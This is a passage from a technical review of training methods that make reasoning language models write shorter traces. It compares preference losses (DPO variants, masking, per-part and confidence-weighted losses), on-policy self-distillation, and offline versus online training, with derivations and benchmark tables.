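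Zhang and colleagues weight the DPO and SFT losses equally, but the two losses don't have equally strong effects on the preferred trace. The SFT loss as printed sums over tokens, so at the start of training its gradient on the preferred trace would be 20 times as large as DPO's if β were 0.1. The AIME results are consistent with a strong SFT component, since those from the combined loss were much closer to SFT's than to DPO's.

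Hong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a likelihood term gets in the way of learning to be brief. They compared losses on the same 7B model, using their pairs from always-solved problems:

| Loss | Updates | MATH-500 accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.2% | – |
| SFT | 350 | 87.0% | 18% |
| DPO | 350 | 90.4% | 38% |
| SimPO | 350 | 89.6% | 32% |
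| ORPO, likelihood plus preference | 350 | 90.0% | 31% |
| LCPO, their own loss | 50 | 92.0% | 57% |

Their loss uses the average probability per token, p(y) = exp(log π_θ(y | x)/|y|), where |y| is the length in tokens. It compares the odds of the two traces:

$$L_{\text{LCPO}} = -\lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

Algebraically, this is the preference part of ORPO without its likelihood part. It doesn't prevent displacement either. With λ = 1, average probabilities of 0.80 for the preferred trace and 0.75 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.56. If both probabilities fall, to 0.60 and 0.40, the loss drops to 0.37.

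LCPO may avoid damage mainly because training stops after 50 updates, before the probabilities have moved far. Training with the other losses ran seven times as long, so the table can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training length. It also doesn't include DPO with a likelihood term, the combination that worked for Pan and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues. The evidence so far supports keeping a likelihood term in longer runs, but very short runs may not need one.

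### The sign of TokenSqueeze's length term

Zhang and colleagues also make the loss depend on how much shorter the preferred trace is. They start from an objective that subtracts a length cost from the usual reward:

$$\text{maximise}\quad r(x,y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}} - \lambda \log |y|$$

The steps that lead to ordinary DPO apply here as well. The best model is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp((r − λ log |y|)/β). Solving for r and subtracting one response's reward from the other's gives

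$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - \lambda \log\frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}$$

The right-hand side should go inside the sigmoid. The loss in the paper has a plus sign before the length term, where the stated objective gives a minus.

The sign determines which pairs matter most. The table shows σ(−z), which sets the strength of the push, as it is at the start of training. It uses λ = 1, as in the paper's appendix.

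| Rejected trace | No length term | Minus sign, as derived | Plus sign, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice as long | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Four times as long | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With the minus sign, the model has to open a wider gap when the rejected trace is much longer, so those pairs have more influence on training. With the plus sign, the loss treats part of the gap as already there, so the same pairs have less influence. Zhang and colleagues write that the term strengthens the signal for pairs with greater compression, which matches the minus sign, but the appendix doesn't derive the loss.

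In their experiments, adding the term shortened correct responses by a further 5% on both AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on AIME 2024 and fell by 0.2 points on MATH-500. The shorter responses suggest that the code has the minus sign and the paper has a misprint, but the effect is too small to settle it.

### Training only on the cuts

When a cut trace and its original form a pair, most of their text is the same. Liu and colleagues object that ordinary DPO then penalises essential steps merely because they appear in the rejected trace. ThoughtFold therefore puts a mask on the loss:

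$$M(y) = \beta \sum_t m_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here m_t is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. The loss is −log σ(M(y_w) − M(y_l)), which is ordinary DPO if every m_t is 1. The masking idea comes from Mask-DPO, which rewards only the correct steps of a preferred response and penalises only the errors in a rejected one.

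The mask depends on whether the cut worked. In the cinema problem from the previous section, step 2 is the abandoned idea about average prices, step 3 works out the child tickets and step 4 the senior tickets. Two of the pairs from that search give the following updates:

| Preferred | Rejected | Made more likely | Made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1, 3, 4 | Steps 1–4 | Step 3 straight after step 1 | Step 2 |
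| Steps 1–4 | Steps 1, 4 | The correct answer after steps 1–4 | Step 4 straight after step 1, and the wrong answer |

In the first pair, the mask leaves out step 4 and the answer, so the loss no longer raises their probability in the short trace while lowering it in the long one. It trains the model to go from step 1 to step 3 and away from step 2. If the cut is at the end of the trace, no step follows it, so by this definition there is no join to reward and the loss acts only on the removed ending.

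Errors in the search carry over to the mask. In the first pair, the loss raises the probability only of the awkward join before step 3, which still replies to the deleted idea. In the second pair, the answer is wrong because the child tickets are missing, yet the loss penalises a correct calculation of the senior tickets. Calculating the senior tickets before the child tickets would have been sound reasoning.

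The mask also leaves many essential steps without a direct training signal, so Liu and colleagues add this loss to the GRPO objective, which rewards every token of a correct trace.

### Separate scores for parts of a response

Masking determines which tokens count toward the loss, but the loss still applies a single sigmoid to the whole pair of responses. *HIPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) divides each response into a restated question, the reasoning and the answer. It computes a DPO loss for each part and another for the whole response, then takes a weighted sum.

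Suppose the gap is 0 for the restated question, 60 for the reasoning and −5 for the answer, so the model favors the wrong answer. The total gap is 55, and with β = 0.1 the ordinary DPO loss is 0.004, so further training barely changes the model. A separate loss for the answer is 0.97, which still gives a strong gradient. Separate losses therefore prevent the gap from a long stretch of reasoning from offsetting a problem in a short answer. Within each part, however, the preferred and rejected versions can still both lose probability.

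The results are mixed. Kachroo and colleagues trained each model in three stages, with weights that favored the question, then the reasoning, then both:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: DPO | Qwen2.5-7B: three stages | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Llama-3.1-8B: DPO | Llama-3.1-8B: three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2% | 77.8% | 90.1% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| MATH-500 | 60.1% | 60.9% | 66.5% | 47.1% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
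| Minerva | 48.3% | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 0.7% |

The comparison changes the training data as well as the loss. GPT-4.1 rewrote answers from Stack Exchange into the three parts, while the DPO baseline used the answers without that division. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from GPT-4.1's text. When Kachroo and colleagues trained Qwen only on the restated question, its average accuracy rose by 4.5 points, even though the loss contained no preference about the reasoning or the answer. Training on the answer alone lowered the average by 6.3 points for Qwen and about 2.1 for Llama.

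The method has not had a real test on long traces either, since training capped sequences at 512 tokens.

### Weighting by confidence

*CAT*, the method of Jiang and colleagues, uses self-certainty to select pairs and then again inside the loss, which builds on SimPO:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta_w}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta_l}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

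The constant γ is a margin that the preferred trace has to clear. SimPO uses one β for both traces, whereas here each has its own, based on ρ(y) = SC(y)/|y|^α, self-certainty divided by a power of length. For two correct traces,

$$\beta_w = \beta_0\,\sigma(\rho(y_w)), \qquad \beta_l = \beta_0\,\sigma(1/\rho(y_l))$$

The loss pushes the probability of a preferred trace up more strongly when the trace is short and confident, and pushes the probability of a rejected trace down more strongly when it is long and hesitant. For two incorrect traces, Jiang and colleagues swap ρ and 1/ρ, just as they reverse the certainty term when selecting pairs.

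Because ρ is positive, every weight is between 0.5β₀ and β₀. Which trace in a pair gets more weight depends on α. The earlier example has an 800-token trace with self-certainty 17 and a 2,600-token trace with self-certainty 12. With α = 0.5, the preferred trace's weight is 0.65β₀ and the rejected trace's is 0.99β₀. With α = 0.25, the weights are 0.96β₀ and 0.64β₀, respectively. By the entanglement argument, displacement is more likely with α = 0.5 than with equal weights, and less likely with α = 0.25.

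An ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B supports the weighting:

| Test | Accuracy: before training | Accuracy: without weighting | Accuracy: with weighting | Tokens: without weighting | Tokens: with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.7% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 2,869 | 2,431 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 58.9% | 10,859 | 9,880 |
| GPQA | 49.2% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 7,877 | 7,781 |

The largest accuracy gain is on AIME, with five more correct answers out of 90 over three runs. The 438-token reduction on MATH-500 is stronger evidence that the weighting helps the model learn to be brief.

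### *CLORE* and a preference that points backwards

*CLORE*, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains on its edited traces without a reference model. They argue that deletions keep the edited trace close enough to the original to make one unnecessary. With y as the original and ỹ as the edited version, the paper prints the loss as

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)]\big)$$

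This loss falls when the original trace becomes more likely relative to the edited one. Yet the paper describes the edited trace as preferred and says that training on the pairs made the model more concise.

It doesn't look like a simple misprint, because the appendix works through the same formula and defends what it does. Training also includes an ordinary reinforcement learning term, which raises the edited trace in proportion to its advantage A. If the pair loss has weight λ, the combined push is

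$$\text{edited: } A - w, \qquad \text{original: } +w, \qquad w = \lambda\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)]\big)$$

Wu and colleagues present w as a way to stop the model from moving too fast towards text it didn't write. w can't exceed λβ, and the pair loss has no effect when the editor deletes nothing.

The ablation results are consistent with the pair loss's sign as printed. Removing the pair loss gave the shortest responses, with lower accuracy on most benchmarks. Raising its weight from 0.05 to 0.2 kept responses longer without consistently improving accuracy. If the pair loss favored the edited traces, removing it should have made responses longer. The brevity therefore seems to come from the reinforcement learning term.

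Reversing the sign would probably achieve little, because without a reference model the shorter trace usually starts with a much higher total log-probability. Suppose the original trace has 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, for a total of −300. The editor deletes 300 tokens, and the new joins lower the log-probability by 10, bringing the total to −220. With β = 0.1, a loss that preferred the edited trace would start at z = 0.1 × 80 = 8, where its gradient with respect to z is only 0.0003 of its maximum. A reference model would remove this initial difference, because the DPO loss depends only on changes from the starting probabilities.

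The printed sign also works against brevity on problems that the model always solves. In GRPO, every advantage in such a group is 0, so the combined push on the edited trace is just −w, which favors the original. Hong and colleagues found that these are the problems where teaching brevity is most useful.

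## Can a model learn brevity from a copy of itself, without preference pairs?

On-policy self-distillation needs only one trace per problem and no preference label. The model in training, the student, writes a trace from the problem alone. A copy of the model, the teacher, gets the problem plus an instruction to be concise, and predicts the next token at every position in the student's trace. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains that the teacher generates no text and only scores the student's trace.

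*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced the method with a teacher that sees a verified solution, although Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that this can make reasoning models worse on long traces. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*, replaced the solution with a request for brevity. The loss for a problem x is

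$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here c is the instruction, y_{<t} is the student's text so far, and 𝔼 is the average over traces that the student writes. The teacher's parameters θ̄ are a copy of the student's, fixed between occasional refreshes. This is the reverse KL divergence because the student's distribution comes first, so each token is weighted by the student's probability. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first and weights by the teacher's probability.

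Take two positions in the pencil problem, with made-up probabilities:

| Text so far ends with | Possible next tokens | Student | Concise teacher | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 − 100 = | "80" / any other | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0 |
| 180 − 100 = 80. | "Wait" / "The" | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.38 |

The second value is 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8). The loss has no effect on the subtraction, because the model and its copy agree there, but it makes "Wait" less likely after the model has written the answer.

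DPO would get one label for the pair of pencil traces, which wouldn't show where the longer one went wrong. Self-distillation gets a target distribution at every position, so a 1,000-token trace supplies 1,000 of them. Unlike DPO's loss, the self-distillation loss also has a natural stopping point, because it reaches zero when the student's predictions match the teacher's. But it doesn't measure whether the answer is right.

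*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the two ideas. A frozen teacher scores each of the student's tokens under a prompt for light thinking and again under a prompt for heavy thinking. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.2 under the light prompt and 0.7 under the heavy one, the method penalizes it. This gives a preference for each token without generating a second trace.

### Large savings, with losses on harder problems

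Sang and colleagues first called their method OPSDC and later renamed it CRISP. It is unrelated to Lan and colleagues' saliency pruning, which is also called CRISP.

The next table shows results that Sang and colleagues published with their trained models. They sampled eight answers per question and allowed about 30,000 tokens for each. "Prompt" means the untrained model given the concise instruction. The savings are for the trained model.

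| Test | Qwen3-8B: before | Qwen3-8B: prompt | Qwen3-8B: trained | Qwen3-8B: tokens saved | Qwen3-14B: before | Qwen3-14B: prompt | Qwen3-14B: trained | Qwen3-14B: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 56.9% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 56.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 72.9% | 32.9% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 73.8% | 37.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 32.1% |
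| GPQA-Diamond | 61.5% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 36.2% | 62.2% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 39.7% |
| MMLU | 81.9% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 44.7% | 85.1% | 84.9% | 84.2% | 43.1% |

The models shortened their output least on AIME, even though the training loss included no measure of difficulty. Accuracy still fell there, and the 8B model's drop on AIME 2025 amounts to about 28 fewer correct answers out of 240.

Most of that drop was already present in the teacher. The instruction alone lowered the 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 8.3 points, and the student learned to imitate the weaker, prompted model. Training then saved more tokens than the prompt alone (28.4% against 13.9%) and lowered accuracy further. Refreshing the teacher probably contributes to this, because the new teacher is an already briefer student that also receives the concise instruction.

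A milder instruction asks the teacher to keep case analysis and a final check on hard problems. With it, the 8B model scored 65.8% on AIME 2025 and used 17.5% fewer tokens. On MATH-500 it still scored 95.7%, but the token reduction was 31.6%, smaller than with the stricter instruction.

These results are less favourable than those in the original abstract, which reports savings of 57% to 59% on MATH-500 and accuracy gains of 9 to 16 points. The savings held up, but gains that large are impossible from the later baselines of 95.7% and 93.0%. The earlier evaluation must have scored the untrained models much lower, perhaps because a shorter limit cut off their traces or because the grader missed some answers. The later results also give little support to the abstract's conclusion that surplus reasoning causes errors.

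DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained accuracy on all five tests, rising from 71.3% to 82.1% on MATH-500. But with the prompt alone, the untrained model reached 80.8% and beat the trained model on both years of AIME. Sang and colleagues also report 42% to 51% fewer tokens on a test of multi-step planning, with no loss in plan quality. In their ablations, a general request for concision worked better than a target number of tokens.

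### A verbose student gives the teacher verbose text

If the student writes "Wait" after 80, the teacher predicts what follows "Wait". Even a concise model is likely to continue with "let me check", so the teacher's and student's predictions may be close and the loss small, although the whole check is unnecessary. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a cold-start problem in *Better Starts, Better Ends*. The teacher only predicts how to continue text the student has already begun, so a verbose student gets local corrections within its unnecessary steps and never trains on the trace the teacher would have written from the beginning.

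*Muted Distillation* (2026) measured a similar effect in agents, with a much larger model as the teacher. The total thinking grew longer as the teacher was given more of the student's thinking to continue. The teacher also put roughly twice as much probability on words such as "wait" and "hmm". The paper's remedy is to hide the student's thinking from the teacher and exclude it from the loss.

Dong and colleagues instead give the student a better start, in two stages:

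1. The untrained model writes one trace per problem under the concise instruction. A verifier discards those with wrong answers. SFT then trains the model on the rest, cut off at 2,048 tokens, with the instruction removed from the prompt.
2. The resulting model goes through on-policy self-distillation, with the loss covering the first 1,024 tokens of each trace.

Their results for Qwen3-8B include a reimplementation of Sang and colleagues' method, listed here as self-distillation only:

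| Training | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 3,099 | 38.3% | 6,230 | 26.3% | 5,595 |
| None, with concise prompt | 89.2% | 2,045 | 50.0% | 5,210 | 34.6% | 4,953 |
| SFT stage only | 88.2% | 2,057 | 50.0% | 5,273 | 34.6% | 4,862 |
| Self-distillation only | 89.6% | 2,102 | 53.3% | 4,938 | 39.6% | 4,577 |
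| Both stages | 92.0% | 1,115 | 58.3% | 4,067 | 42.1% | 3,991 |

The SFT stage nearly matches the results of the concise prompt, so it does little more than make the prompted behaviour permanent. Adding self-distillation then almost halves output length on MATH-500. Self-distillation from a cold start levelled off at a much smaller reduction, even with further training. The order of the stages also matters, as Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 40.8% in the usual order but 28.3% when Dong and colleagues put SFT last.

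The accuracy gains are hard to interpret because the evaluation cut off every response at 8,192 tokens. With a longer limit, Sang and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 70.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.3% in this evaluation. Much of the apparent improvement could come from traces that now finish within the limit. The token counts exclude responses that hit the limit.

The comparison also changes the teacher along with the student's starting point. In the two-stage method, the first teacher is a copy of the model after SFT, so it is probably terser than the teacher in the cold-start runs. Training the warmed-up student with a teacher copied from the original model would show how much of the benefit comes from better openings.

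### Letting a larger model compress the trace

In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same reverse KL loss as before but apply it to a different text, a summary of the student's trace. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the trace, and a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, summarises it under an instruction to keep everything useful and add nothing new. The student then learns to match the teacher's next-token predictions along the summary, with neither model seeing the original trace at this stage.

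Yang and colleagues see a weakness in distilling on only the student's traces or only the teacher's. A student trained on its own traces learns to match the teacher in the middle of redundant reasoning, which may reinforce the redundancy. When it trains on the teacher's traces, it learns from contexts it would seldom produce, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A compressed version of the student's trace is meant to keep the student's approach and drop the repetition.

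The alternatives were tested on GSM8K, two years of AIME, a programming test and a long-document test. A question counts as solved if at least one of four answers is right. The averages below are recalculated from the individual test results because some of the printed averages don't match those results.

| Text used for training | Questions solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 8,200 |
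| Student's traces | 70.5% | 10,400 |
| Student's traces, compressed by the student | 70.4% | 7,900 |
| Larger model's traces | 70.3% | 10,800 |
| Larger model's traces, compressed by that model | 69.8% | 9,900 |
| Student's traces, compressed by the larger model | 71.5% | 6,100 |

The trained versions differ little in accuracy, though counting the best of four answers can hide a loss in reliability. They differ much more clearly in length. Training on either set of uncompressed traces made the student's output longer than before, which fits the cold-start argument for the student's traces but not for the larger model's. Compression by the larger model led to shorter output than compression by the student, and shorter output than Sang and colleagues' method with Qwen3-8B as the teacher (7,600 tokens).

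The claim that the summaries stay close to the student's own writing is weaker. In a sample of 100, they were 93% shorter than the originals. Their average semantic cosine similarity to the originals was 0.81. This shows that the content is related, but not that the student would produce such text from the problem alone. Like other rewritten traces, the summaries are off-policy. The method also doesn't check answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the student may learn from incorrect traces.

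### The teacher's context can matter more than its content

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined the original version, in which the teacher sees a solution, on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The method helped only some models in some settings, and it usually made output longer. For three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, average accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, and output grew by 18%.

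One of their experiments paired a student that reasoned at length with a teacher whose reasoning mode was switched off. The student's output shrank by 26%, and its accuracy fell from 53.5% to 36.6%. The student picked up the teacher's terse style even though the teacher had the solution in its prompt.

The content of the solution mattered little. Li and colleagues gave some teachers a solved example of an unrelated problem. Across five models trained on 1,024-token traces, average accuracy was 48.5% with the unrelated example and 48.6% with the real solution, both about a point below the average before training. Qwen3-1.7B improved as much with wrong answers in the teacher's prompt as with correct ones. So changing the prompt can shift the teacher's predictions for reasons unrelated to the information added. An instruction to be concise could have similar side effects, but Li and colleagues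 didn't test one.

They also found that the teacher and student differ most near the start of a trace. Training on the first 256 tokens of a 1,024-token trace gave better accuracy and shorter output than training on the last 256. This supports Dong and colleagues' decision to restrict the loss to the opening, but it also makes a poor opening more harmful.

The direction of the KL divergence had no consistent effect. Reverse KL lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 30.3 points and forward KL lowered it by 4.4, but reverse KL worked better for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The size of the initial disagreement didn't predict whether training would help, but a joint rise in the student's uncertainty and gradient size was a warning sign of collapse.

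However, the method uses far less compute than GRPO. Training Qwen3-8B for fifty updates on mathematics took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 280 for GRPO. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation, but only to 63.4% with GRPO. Much of the difference in compute comes from the amount of text, since self-distillation used one trace of at most 1,024 tokens per problem and GRPO used eight of up to 24,576.

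### When it is worth writing the better trace out

Self-distillation with a concise teacher needs no answer key, so developers can use it on problems that no verifier can check. Where a verifier exists, written-out traces have an advantage because developers can test them before training on them, as Yao and colleagues do. The concise teacher never finishes a trace, so there is no answer to check, and the loss does not show that the teacher has become worse at AIME.

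*OPSD Compresses What RLVR Teaches* applied self-distillation separately to the student's correct and incorrect traces. Training only on correct traces shortened responses and preserved accuracy, while training only on incorrect ones lowered accuracy. However, filtering for correct traces checks only the student's original reasoning, so the shorter reasoning favoured by the teacher could still be wrong.

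People can also read a rewritten trace, as Wang and colleagues did to find flawed logic behind correct answers. A reader can compare an edited trace with its original and see whether the edit removed a useful check. Lowering the probability of "Wait" affects useful and useless checks alike, and leaves no edited text to inspect.

Explicit traces are therefore most valuable on hard problems with checkable answers, where asking for brevity is most likely to reduce accuracy. Developers who prefer self-distillation can at least test the teacher with its concise prompt on such problems before training. For Qwen3-8B, that test would have revealed most of the accuracy loss on AIME 2025.

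## How do these methods compare with offline preference learning and online reinforcement learning?

In a controlled comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, training on fresh responses mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Methods that edit traces mostly beat length penalties in the papers that introduced them, though often by small margins. Offline training takes much less compute than online training, and a better loss function may close part of the performance gap between them.

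### From one batch to a new one at every step

The methods described so far differ in how often the model writes new training text:

| New training text | Methods |
|---|---|
| Once, before training | TokenSqueeze, *DAST*, ConPress, the 50-update runs of Hong and colleagues |
| Once per round | STaR, the iterative method of Pang and colleagues |
| Every 5 to 100 updates | Semi-online DPO |
| At every step | Self-rewriting, ThoughtFold, *CLORE*, on-policy self-distillation |

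Self-rewriting, ThoughtFold and CLORE all run inside online reinforcement learning, so they edit traces that the model has just written. TokenSqueeze uses fixed pairs, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation because the pairs can't change as the model improves.

The choice of loss is separate from the choice between fresh and stored traces. ThoughtFold applies a form of DPO to fresh traces, and some offline methods apply a reinforcement learning loss to stored ones.

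Online training on a model's own corrections predates most of this work. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct their own answers. Arora and Zanette (2025) point out in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that SCoRe relied on a scripted procedure. Later reasoning models learned to check their work and backtrack within a single trace.

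### The same model under each schedule

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For instruction following, they trained separate models on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair.

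The mathematics scores below are average accuracy over 50 answers per problem. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure instruction following, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
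| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's main table of instruction-following results appears to have two headings swapped. The columns here follow a later table that repeats some of the same scores.)

On Math500, DPO scored 5.2 points higher when the training responses were refreshed every 100 updates than when it was fully offline. Online DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6 points. On instruction following, the gap between offline and online DPO was 23 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. GRPO scored higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO scored higher, 60.1 to 55.0, with an older version of GPT-4.

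Lanchantin and colleagues also tried other losses on the mathematics problems, but none helped much. They added a likelihood term to DPO, paired every correct response with every incorrect one in a grouped loss, and combined that grouped loss with GRPO's.

Fresh data likely has an advantage because stored pairs contain the mistakes of an earlier model. Suppose a model drops a minus sign in 30% of its attempts and misreads the question in 5%. Training might reduce the sign errors to 2% while misreadings rise to 10%. The stored pairs would still contain six sign errors for every misreading, even though misreadings would now be five times as common as sign errors in new samples.

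Fresh data may also reduce likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred response's probability described earlier. That probability didn't fall much in the online and semi-online runs, and Lanchantin and colleagues give this as the reason a likelihood term didn't help.

Besides using fresh responses, some runs updated the reference model, whereas an offline run keeps the original one. When online DPO on mathematics kept a fixed reference model, response lengths collapsed and the validation reward was lower. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effects of new data and an updated reference model.

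The experiment also used only one 8-billion-parameter model, which writes fairly ordinary solutions rather than the long traces of a reasoning model. The reported errors reflect variation between sampled answers, not between repeated training runs. The mathematics reward depended only on correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how often a method that shortens traces needs to refresh its preference pairs.

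### A stronger offline loss

Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, kept the data fixed and changed the loss. They begin with a simple update for stored traces:

$$\text{update} \propto R\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}\;\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

R is 1 for a correct trace and −1 for an incorrect one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the trace's token probabilities, so training pushes less against an incorrect trace as that trace becomes less likely. By then, however, training may already have lowered the probability of steps that also appear in correct traces.

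Future policy approximation replaces this factor with a prediction of what the probability will be later in training. For each token, the prediction is

$$\hat\pi \propto \pi_\theta^{\,1+\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,-\lambda}$$

It assumes that the model will keep moving in the same direction. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and training has lowered the probability of one from 0.7 to 0.6. With λ = 2, the predicted probability is 0.38. The loss therefore starts easing off while the actual probability is still 0.6.

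Oh and colleagues sampled eight traces per problem from each model and trained on them offline:

| Loss | Qwen3-4B-Base: MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base: average of seven tests | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 38.8% | 43.2% | 29.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 47.9% | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| DPO + likelihood | 64.7% | 45.3% | 44.2% | 29.5% |
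| Simple offline update | 66.7% | 46.3% | 43.8% | 29.7% |
| Future policy approximation | 74.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% | 30.9% |

The method beat DPO by 5.1 points on MATH-500 with the Qwen model, about as much as Lanchantin and colleagues gained by refreshing the data. The choice of loss can matter a good deal offline, even if it mattered little in their online runs. The starting model matters too, since every method improved Llama much less. Adding a likelihood term to DPO made it worse on Qwen, so the earlier evidence that this term helps doesn't apply to every set of pairs.

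Oh and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the weaker push against incorrect traces, but this explanation is less well supported than the gain itself. Using the prediction for incorrect traces alone raised the average by only 1.6 points over the simple update, compared with 5.5 for the full method. Using it for correct traces alone made the model collapse.

### Trace editing against length penalties

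Several of the papers compare their methods with the length penalty of Arora and Zanette. An incorrect response gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets

$$r = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the correct responses to the same prompt. With α = 0.2, a correct response scores 0.85 if it is one standard deviation longer than average and 0.95 if it is one standard deviation shorter. Because α is below 1, any correct response still scores higher than an incorrect one.

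Liu and colleagues compared ThoughtFold with this penalty and with Short-RL, which builds on the penalty from Kimi k1.5. Each cell gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, then average tokens:

| Model | GRPO | Arora–Zanette penalty | Short-RL | ThoughtFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.3% / 10,256 | 64.2% / 4,987 | 64.6% / 4,850 | 67.4% / 4,496 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.3% / 8,194 | 68.3% / 4,877 | 69.8% / 4,777 | 72.5% / 4,191 |
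| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% / 9,932 | 75.9% / 6,215 | 75.7% / 6,037 | 79.0% / 5,874 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.7% / 9,259 | 77.5% / 5,867 | 78.1% / 5,831 | 80.8% / 5,536 |

The strongest evidence for editing comes from AIME 2025, where the two methods produced outputs of nearly equal length. Qwen3-8B scored 65.4% with ThoughtFold at 11,670 tokens and 60.0% with the Arora–Zanette penalty at 11,547. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were 69.7% and 61.5%, both at about 11,300 tokens. Knowing where to cut seems to help most on hard problems.

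S-GRPO, a more recent method, came closer to ThoughtFold's results. It cuts a trace at successive points and gives larger rewards to correct answers from earlier cuts. On the four benchmarks that both methods report, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.6% with 4,635 tokens using S-GRPO, and 82.4% with 4,425 tokens using ThoughtFold. Liu and colleagues copied the S-GRPO results from that method's paper because its code wasn't available.

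ThoughtFold also needs its online component, GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the preference loss alone, accuracy fell to 73.6%, although output shrank to 4,787 tokens. When they kept GRPO but removed the mask that limits the preference loss to selected steps, accuracy was 75.8%, lower than with GRPO alone. The gains thus depend on combining GRPO's reward for correct answers with the masked preference loss.

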